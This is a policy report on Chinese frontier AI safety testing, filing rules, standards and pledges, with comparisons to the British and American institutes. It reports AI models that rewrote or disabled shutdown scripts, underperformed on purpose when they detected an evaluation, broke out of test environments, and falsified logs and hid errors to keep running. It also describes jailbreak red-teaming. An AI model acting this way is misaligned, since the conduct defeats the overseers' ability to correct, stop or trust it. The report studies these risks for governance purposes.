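| Uncontrolled AI research | AI development outside intended control | All models green |
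| Self-replication | Whether a model can copy itself, and whether it tends to | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure and deliberate underperformance | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge and correcting faulty procedures | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

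A seventh area, collusion, concerned groups of agents that cooperate in fraud.

The result for biology and chemistry is cautious because a model may answer difficult test questions correctly and still be of little help to someone who lacks equipment, materials and practical skill. The laboratory said it would need a detailed analysis of how an attack might happen to draw a firmer conclusion. Its persuasion result is easier to interpret because the testers could observe changes of opinion directly, though these may not last beyond the experiment.

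An updated report, version 1.5, came out in early 2026 and covered newer models and more work on agents. The researchers studied what they called "mis-evolution", in which an agent becomes less safe as it adds to its own memory and tools. They also observed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and tested self-replication when computing resources were scarce. Unlike the first report, the update proposed and tested countermeasures.

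Shanghai AI Lab has released DeepSafe, a toolkit with more than 25 datasets for safety tests, including benchmarks from the technical reports. A companion tool, DeepScan, helps diagnose why a model failed. Other researchers can therefore repeat some of the experiments on models they can access, which checks the results better than a fuller written account would.

The laboratory also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a more realistic test of cyberattack ability. Many earlier tests gave a model one machine with a known weakness. PACEbench uses several machines, does not reveal which are vulnerable, and includes working defences. Seven leading models could exploit some simple weaknesses but did much worse in complex networks, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall.

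The researchers concluded in late 2025 that the seven models they tested did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks. That conclusion is already dated, because it can't rule out dangerous capabilities in newer models, and by August 2026 Concordia AI was reporting that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold.

### How Concordia AI's risk index works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025 to compare models over time. Version 1 tracked the risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, and loss of control in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* calls the platform the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

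Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The capability score measures how well the model does on tasks relevant to the danger, such as finding software weaknesses. The safety score measures how well it refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks or answers honestly. The risk index combines the two, so a capable model with weak safeguards ranks as riskier than an equally capable model with strong ones.

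Concordia AI's summary does not include the formula for the index, but it does define a related measure, the "risk Pareto frontier". A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Three imaginary models show how it works:

| Model | Capability | Safety | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | Yes |
| B | 70 | 65 | No |
| C | 60 | 40 | Yes |

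Model B is not on the frontier because model A is both more capable and less safe. Model C is less capable than A but also less safe, so neither is clearly riskier. If A's developer improves the model's safeguards and raises its safety score to 70, no model will be both more capable and less safe than B, so B will join the frontier even though it has not changed. The frontier helps identify the models that deserve attention first, but being on it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

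The index has a similar limitation. It compares models on a set of tests but does not estimate the probability of a disaster. If a model's index doubles, the chance that someone will use it in an attack does not necessarily double.

### What the monitor found

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found record risk levels in all four areas. Over a year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure tracks only the riskiest model so far in each area, it can never fall, and one careless release could raise it even if most developers were improving.

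The results for individual developers were more mixed. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three areas other than loss of control. The index for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, rose sharply for loss of control, and the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose sharply for biological risks. Since sharp increases occurred at both Chinese and American companies, nationality alone does not reliably indicate risk.

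Reasoning models scored much higher on capability than other models but roughly the same on safety. Most of the models on the risk frontier were reasoning models. Open and closed models scored about the same overall, although the most capable models were mostly closed.

Cyberattack abilities grew fastest. The best score on a test of exploiting software weaknesses went from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the best score on a harder set of security puzzles went from 25 to 40. With the best score above 90, the first test will soon stop distinguishing between strong models, so the programme needs harder tests.

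In biology, four models did better than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and two did better on cloning scenarios. Safeguards lagged behind these capabilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20%. On a different set, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, so a safety score can depend heavily on which questions are chosen.

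The evidence on loss of control was less direct. Concordia AI treated dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on its honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Dishonesty would make a model harder to supervise, but a model can lie to please a user without any tendency to resist control. The 50% rise in the loss-of-control index is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the improvement in hacking scores.

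Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, which added harmful manipulation as a fifth area. According to Xinhua, this version covered more than 80 models from 16 companies and came with a database of over 200 benchmarks.

In August Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increases in the first report were much smaller, at 17% to 50%. The platform had also moved to a new version, so new tests or a new scale may account for part of the jump. Running the same older models through both versions would show how much of the increase came from these changes.

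### Shared platforms and another ministry benchmark

Other Chinese institutions provide tools and question sets for testers but have published fewer findings on frontier risk. OpenCompass, an open platform from Shanghai AI Lab, lets researchers compare models on many benchmarks, mainly of general abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and coding. The results are useful background for safety testers, who need to know what a model can do, but a high ranking does not mean that a model is safe.

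BAAI released FlagSafe in May 2026 with several universities and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. FlagSafe brings together research projects on attacking models to find weaknesses, defending them, and studying their internal workings, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The study of internal workings distinguishes it from CAICT's benchmark and Concordia AI's monitor. This research, if it succeeds, could help explain why a model fails a test, and perhaps detect a model that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

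In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which belongs to the industry ministry, began recruiting companies and experts for another benchmark. Chen lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories. Its method combines human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a model large numbers of unusual inputs to see what goes wrong.

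None of the six dimensions is explicitly about weapons or loss of control. The centre said the project was needed because existing frameworks cannot meet complex governance needs and companies need a standard testing platform to help them comply with rules. CAICT had similarly written in January that China lacked an authoritative, unified system of safety tests. Both bodies answer to the same ministry, and CAICT had already released version 2.0 of its own benchmark. A second benchmark may fill gaps in the first, but it makes a single standard less likely unless the ministry decides how the two fit together.

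### Where the results agree and where they clash

CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab appear to contradict each other on the risk of cyberattacks. In July 2025, CAICT rated 11 of the 15 coding models it tested medium or high risk and warned that such models could enable large-scale automated attacks. That same month, Shanghai AI Lab placed every model it tested in the green zone for cyber offence.

The two results are compatible because the testers measured different things. CAICT looked mainly at whether a model would produce harmful code on request, while Shanghai AI Lab looked at whether it could carry out difficult attacks. A model can comply with harmful requests but lack the skill to carry out such attacks. Weak safeguards were tolerable when models' abilities were low, but they become more dangerous as models improve. Hacking scores were rising quickly at the time, according to Concordia AI's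 figures.

The disagreement over loss of control is deeper. CAICT ranked it as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025, just after Concordia AI's monitor had recorded its largest increase in that area. The increase does not refute CAICT's judgement, because CAICT was judging how likely a disaster was, while Concordia AI was measuring possible warning signs. But it is a reason to test more often, which CAICT accepted in principle when it added loss of control to its benchmark.

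The programmes agree most clearly that safeguards are uneven and that many fail under pressure. CAICT found this with malicious code and agents. Concordia AI found it with 31 jailbreak methods, against which 40% of models scored above 80. Only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 in every test. CAICT and Concordia AI used different tasks, so their agreement is meaningful. Agreement between Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab is weaker evidence because they wrote the framework together and share many assumptions about which risks matter.

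CAICT acknowledges that results from different Chinese testers are hard to compare because the testers have not agreed on methods, datasets or measures. It also notes that the behaviour of AI applications depends strongly on the setting and is difficult to reproduce. Results would be easier to compare if every programme tested the same set of models each year, even if each kept its own questions.

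### How far outsiders can check the results

CAICT's anonymised results are useful for judging the state of the industry but nearly useless for choosing a model. In the coding tests, eleven of the fifteen models were medium or high risk, so at most four were in the two milder grades. Alibaba had nine models in the test, so at least five of them must have been medium or high risk. DeepSeek had two, which could both have been among the best or the worst.

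Anonymity can help a tester that depends on companies to volunteer. A developer may be more willing to submit a model if a bad result stays private, and may then fix the problem. For the 2026 tests, CAICT planned to issue certificates as well as publish results. A certificate shows customers that a model was tested, but they also need to know which tests it passed and how well.

Concordia AI's findings are easier to check because it names model families and uses many public benchmarks. Another laboratory could run the same questions on the same model and compare the scores. But public questions can end up in a model's training data along with their answers, which may inflate its score. Keeping the questions secret avoids that problem but requires outsiders to trust the tester.

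As a compromise, a tester could keep its questions private and let a second institution repeat a sample of the tests. The American institute's tests of Chinese models provide some outside check, but they do not replicate CAICT's tests. In March 2026, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results, but foreign institutes would have little reason to accept results for models they cannot identify.

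### Testing after release

In July 2025, CAICT ran its coding tests on open models that were already public, and it published the full results in November. An open model with weak safeguards would have spread widely in those four months. Concordia AI reports more often, every quarter, but it too monitors models already in circulation.

Tests after release can lead a company to strengthen its online service or its next model, and can warn customers about what they are using. But they cannot prevent the release of a dangerous open model. To prevent that, a tester needs access to the model before release and enough time to examine it, and the developer has to be willing to delay.

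CAICT's January 2026 report describes how METR, an American evaluation group, has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before deployment. In China, a company that registers for CAICT's tests could in principle submit an unreleased model, but the published rounds don't indicate that any frontier developer has done so. Shanghai AI Lab's framework also assumes that someone will apply the red and yellow lines before a release. The lab's public reports show that the method can produce a verdict, and the next step would be for a developer to hold back a model based on that verdict.

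### Content security beside frontier risk

Chinese tests often assess political or legal compliance and physical danger within the same framework. According to CAICT's November 2025 report, foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

This can make an overall safety score misleading. If a model blocks nearly all banned political content but often helps with cyberattacks, an average of the two results could look respectable and hide the failure that matters most to people outside China. CAICT's agent tests avoid this problem by reporting content and conduct separately, which revealed the contrast between them.

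The two kinds of test can also favour opposite design choices. The joint test of R1 treated sensitive material in the model's intermediate reasoning as a content security risk. A developer might improve the content score by hiding the reasoning or training the model to keep such material out of it. But CAICT also recommends monitoring a model's reasoning to detect deception, which works only if the reasoning is visible and reflects what the model is doing. Training a model to avoid suspicious-looking reasoning could make it appear safer on both kinds of test while making deception harder to find.

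## How standards, filing rules and pledges turn tests into obligations

Neither CAICT nor Shanghai AI Lab can make a developer act on a bad test result. Developers become obliged to act only when someone with authority writes the finding into a regulation or standard, or when they promise to act on it. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng based on Concordia AI's research, explains that Chinese AI policy ranges from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The binding regulations deal mostly with content security, while frontier risk appears mainly in the voluntary standards.

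### Filing a public chatbot

China's main binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other departments issued in 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots, must also undergo a security assessment and file with the CAC.

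The Measures contain almost no detail on how filing works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the procedure together from policy documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024. Bit Wise, who writes under a pseudonym for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes roughly these steps:

1. The company registers its algorithm with the CAC. This is largely a formality, and for many products the process ends here.
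2. A generative service for the public then needs a second, much harder filing. The company tests its own model against a national standard, or hires a tester of its choice.
3. The company submits a report on its safety, along with its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It creates test accounts so that the authorities can question the model before launch.
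5. If the officials are dissatisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.
6. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the company can launch.

Some of the lawyers believed that provincial CAC offices ran the official tests, while others thought the offices only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some also said the CAC had outsourced tests to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. If a member of CnAISDA is among them, that member already does compulsory testing for the state.

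Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reports that many companies only register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. No company formally fails, but a company cannot launch until it satisfies the CAC. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

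The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* put the number of filings at more than 6,000 in March 2026, though that total appears to include the simpler algorithm registrations. Review usually takes two to five months. Vendors on Taobao, a shopping site, offered to prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000), a much greater burden for a student start-up than for a large company.

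After a service launches, officials can still inspect it and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. The Chinese state already has access to models before release and the authority to keep them off the market, both of which CnAISDA lacks.

### What the filing tests for

Companies test their models against the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

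| Group | Risks | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

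The company needs at least 2,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be free of all 31 risks. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

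The standard also requires companies to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Checkers then examine at least 4,000 items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable.

The standard's 31 risks do not include loss of human control, help with cyberattacks or help with weapons. Instructions for making a weapon might count as content that other laws prohibit, but a company can meet the standard without testing whether its model provides them. TC260's technical document of February 2024 had told companies to pay attention to such long-term risks. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, found that the draft national standard dropped that passage three months later, and the final list of risks does not restore it. The compulsory self-tests therefore cover almost no frontier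 risks. The CAC's own tests could go further, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content security to be central to them.

The method would also be a poor way to test for frontier risk. The draft required a model to answer a bank of questions, but did not require testers to try to trick it. The test could therefore miss a model that refuses a direct question but answers the same question when it is disguised.

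The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies treat it as a minimum. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, says provincial officials often want more than the standard requires. When the draft required 2,000 questions, NetEase advised companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000. NetEase has a commercial interest in strict enforcement. One of its subsidiaries and RealAI, which sells safety testing, are among the 41 organisations that drafted the final standard.

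### Models that filing misses

Filing is a weak check on new capabilities because the public registry lists families of models rather than versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The standard requires companies to repeat their self-assessment after an important update, but Bit Wise found that the draft did not make clear which updates were important. This gap may matter little for political content, since a company can reuse its filters, but it is serious for frontier risk, because a dangerous ability is most likely to appear in a new version. The registry also leaves out military research, overseas operations and models that companies use only internally.

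Open models are even harder to regulate this way, because the Measures apply to services and their wording does not clearly cover a developer that only posts a model for download. A company that builds a public chatbot from that model has to file, but by then anyone else can have downloaded it too.

Some developers go beyond the rules. Zhipu AI says it uses NetEase to test its models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, which suggests that the compliance industry could do some frontier testing if the CAC demanded it. So far there is little demand, and ChinaTalk reports that poor results from leading Chinese companies on such tests have drawn little official response.

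The CAC could add frontier risks to the filing without a new institute, because the deadlines, paperwork and power to refuse already exist. But it would need testers with expertise in biology and cybersecurity, and a way to examine each important new version. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of AI in biology.

### TC260's three frameworks

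Frontier risk is much more prominent in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance, has published a new version during China's national cybersecurity week every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the framework lets the CAC keep its influence over AI policy without rushing out new binding rules.

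Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into three types: flaws in the technology, harm from its use, and wider effects on society. Geopolitechs likens version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. Version 2.0 added more than 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as the ability to return to an earlier version of a model. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

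Version 3.0, from September 2026, adds detailed sections on agents and on robots and other AI with a physical body. Parts of it read like a digest of recent safety tests. TC260 describes models that rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that performed worse on purpose once they detected an evaluation, and models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems. It attributes these cases only to industry reports. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy.

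The framework turns laboratory findings into official categories of risk, but it does not require anyone to act on them. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng describes version 3.0 as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products and that companies may adopt to win users' trust.

The next step is a national standard, which can be slow. The filing standard took effect about 20 months after it first appeared as a technical document in February 2024. At that pace, a standard that TC260 began when it published version 3.0 would take effect around the middle of 2028. But the CAC can impose requirements before a standard is ready. Companies had to base their filing assessments on the 2024 document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, while the standard was still in preparation.

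Regulation can move faster than standards. The CAC published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025 and issued the final version jointly with four other agencies in April 2026, and the rules took effect in July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that the final rules ban virtual partners for minors but are easier on companies in other ways, such as dropping the draft's requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. The speed of these rules suggests that slow progress on frontier risk is mostly a matter of priorities.

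Another binding rule from April 2026 could apply to dangerous research before a product exists. The industry ministry and nine other institutions now require universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. How strict the reviews are will depend largely on supporting standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to develop. CAICT is also exploring whether to open a review centre, so it could end up applying criteria that its own staff drafted.

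### How laboratory staff come to write national standards

In March 2026 TC260 gave AI safety its own working group. A group on emerging technologies had previously handled it alongside subjects such as quantum computing. The new group's leaders (Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT and three vice-chairs from security bodies) have a formal role in deciding which standards China drafts first. A laboratory with no legal power can thus influence companies, because its staff help to write standards that the standards authority issues and the CAC expects companies to meet.

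The filing standard is an early example. Its drafting organisations include three members of CnAISDA (Tsinghua, Peking University and the Institute of Automation), but not CAICT. They also include Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose models must meet the standard. Developers know what is practical, but they have little reason to propose tests they expect to fail.

The individual drafters include a Wang Yingchun and a Xu Jia, who share their names with two researchers at Shanghai AI Lab. They also include a Pan Xudong, who is probably the Fudan University scientist who led the 2024 study of models copying themselves, since Fudan is one of the drafting organisations. Self-replication is still not among the 31 risks. The standard was meant to support filing for services that influence public opinion, and having relevant experts among the drafters did not change that purpose.

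Laboratory staff also explain policy to the public. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab wrote a commentary for the CAC's website on version 2.0 of the framework. According to China Daily, Wang called the shift from simply preventing risks to keeping AI under human control a "major leap".

At the working group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". AI Safety in China reports that the six priorities TC260 published a few days later were more conventional: the grading of AI applications, the assessment of companies' safety maturity, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails and data protection. Work on agents has gone furthest. In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. It dealt mainly with data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread between systems,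 but also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The priority on maturity probably explains the model that Xu Jia presented at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. Maturity scales usually run from improvised procedures to routine, regularly improved ones. An AI developer's grade might depend on whether it has a safety team, tests every version and can withdraw a faulty one. This could suit frontier risk better than a bank of questions, because it examines how a company would handle a danger that nobody had predicted. But a company can have excellent procedures on paper and still release a dangerous model. A grade also wouldn't bind anyone until a regulator or an important customer asked for it.

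### Company pledges

Companies have promised to manage frontier risks in ways that no Chinese regulation yet requires. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu AI joined AI companies from several other countries in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and to hold back a model if they could not keep those risks below a set threshold.

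In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed similar commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The version that CnAISDA helped launch in July 2025 put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it. In February 2026, 13 companies made another pledge, on the safety of agents.

AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. A year later, SemiAnalysis found a low rate of published safety results, but this is weaker evidence of broken promises because its count goes back to 2021, well before the pledges.

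Company practice shows some signs of change. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and curbs on offensive cyber uses of Moonshot's model, Kimi, in October. Holding back part of a release is close to what the Seoul commitments call for. However, one staged release does not show that a company has set a threshold or would cancel a launch.

Whether a company signed the pledge is a poor guide to its safety work, as DeepSeek's record shows. DeepSeek was missing from the 2025 renewal, but it later paid Concordia AI for one of the most detailed public assessments of a Chinese model. It also helped draft TC260's guidelines on AI ethics and safety, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). A pledge would be more informative if the alliance published a yearly account of what each signatory had done.

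### The OpenClaw warnings

The spread of the OpenClaw agent in early 2026 tested how this system responds to a sudden problem without a central institute. The first official warning came on 5 February, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database reported security risks in some versions. The national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT) issued a broader warning in mid-March. About a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

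CNCERT then wrote more detailed guidance, with separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software. The industry alliance collected good practice from cloud providers and tested their services. CAICT and two universities found and patched a vulnerability. Beijing-AISI built a tool for security audits, and Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed a framework for protecting the agent at each stage of its use.

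The response was quick in areas that Chinese agencies already knew well. They had established channels for reporting software flaws, and the public paid attention. The lobster manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. The alliance also sensibly concentrated on cloud providers, since a few companies can secure a service for many users at once.

CNCERT, the security ministry, TC260 and cybersecurity companies all produced guidance on using the same program safely, and much of it overlapped. This probably did little harm, because different readers trust different sources. Duplication would do more harm in testing, where several teams might repeat the easy experiments and leave the difficult ones undone.

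The agencies were weaker on prevention. More than five weeks passed between the ministry's first warning and CNCERT's, while OpenClaw spread rapidly. Users could install it themselves, so the filing system gave officials no obvious point to stop it. ChinaTalk noted in March that agents still had no dedicated national rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that TC260 had published guidelines for grading and handling AI emergencies the previous September, but the newsletter's later account of the OpenClaw episode does not mention anyone using them.

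The warnings also dealt mainly with attackers, faulty software and misunderstood instructions, and less with what an agent might do on its own initiative. At about the same time, a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile studied that problem by putting ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something harmful. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Models with stronger reasoning behaved no better, and they tended to break rules openly and justify it instead of deceiving people.

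## How the British, American and Japanese institutes compare

No agency led China's response to OpenClaw. Britain, the United States and Japan each have an institute that could take charge of the technical side of such a problem, though none of the three can make a developer hand over a model. The institutes have become less alike since 2024. The British one is a well-funded laboratory at the centre of government, the American one is a small testing office that increasingly answers to the White House, and the Japanese one mainly coordinates other bodies.

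### Britain's laboratory inside government

The UK AISI hires its own researchers and is part of a ministry, so it has government backing but no statutory powers. It took its current name in February 2025, when technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would focus on serious AI risks with security implications, according to ADS Advance's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025).

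The British institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up that department. The institute then moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other ministries, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The reorganisation also created a taskforce close to the prime minister to run overall AI strategy.

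The British institute's budget is public, so outsiders can see whether its funding rises or falls, which they cannot do for safety work at any of CnAISDA's members. DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, enough to maintain its current operations. These planned amounts were not guaranteed, and the department has since lost its functions to other ministries.

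In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The institute studies cyberattacks, weak safeguards, and whether AI can copy itself, manipulate people or do AI research on its own. It also funds outside researchers and gives away much of its testing software. The American institute used one of these tools, Inspect, in its tests of DeepSeek.

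Developers give the institute access to leading models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the institute's specialists tested a chatbot in May 2026 by trying to get it to explain how to make anthrax. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm.

A university could attack a chatbot in much the same way, but judging how dangerous its answers are requires secret knowledge of weapons. Early access lets the institute report a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it.

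The British institute also tests Chinese models such as Kimi K3, but it cannot count on early access to them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law.

The committee praised the institute's work but found the arrangement fragile. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment.

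Such powers would change the institute's relationship with developers, who currently cooperate partly because it is not a regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator could hold the powers and rely on the institute for technical advice, though companies might then be more guarded with the institute too.

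The British institute has been willing to deliver unwelcome news. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. That day The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. CnAISDA's founding initiative also warned of catastrophic risks but did not assess whether existing safeguards work.

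### America's testing office

The American institute is a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST (2025) announced in June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay within the agency. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The centre published all of its tests of Chinese models discussed here under the name CAISI.

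The centre's mandate combines safety, security and commercial competition. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden flaws and foreign influence, monitors the international AI race, and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies. Loss of human control is not among the named risks, but the wording could cover it.

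The American centre's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the centre had added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the president's AI plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before their public release.

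The centre also gets versions of models that customers never see. For a July 2026 report, it tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their guardrails switched off, including filters that block questions about weapons. This lets testers measure what a model could do for an attacker who got around the filters, or who stole the model and ran it without them.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director.

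Control over the centre has also been shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science and technology adviser and to the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and funding.

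The centre has meanwhile become less open. Members of Congress asked in August why it had stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, and in late November the newest model assessment on its website was still from July. In August the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

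In September 2026 leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The centre would be the obvious body to check compliance. But ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The president had described the pact as "tremendous self-policing".

### American tests of Chinese models

Testing Chinese models is an official part of the American centre's job. The president's AI Action Plan of 2025 told it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. It has since reported on several DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. (Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI.)

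The politics are most obvious in the first of these reports, on DeepSeek. When it came out in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The report on Kimi K2 Thinking gave models a "CCP alignment score" for their agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, NIST says. Lutnick's boast doesn't make the tests wrong, but it gives readers a reason to examine the methods closely.

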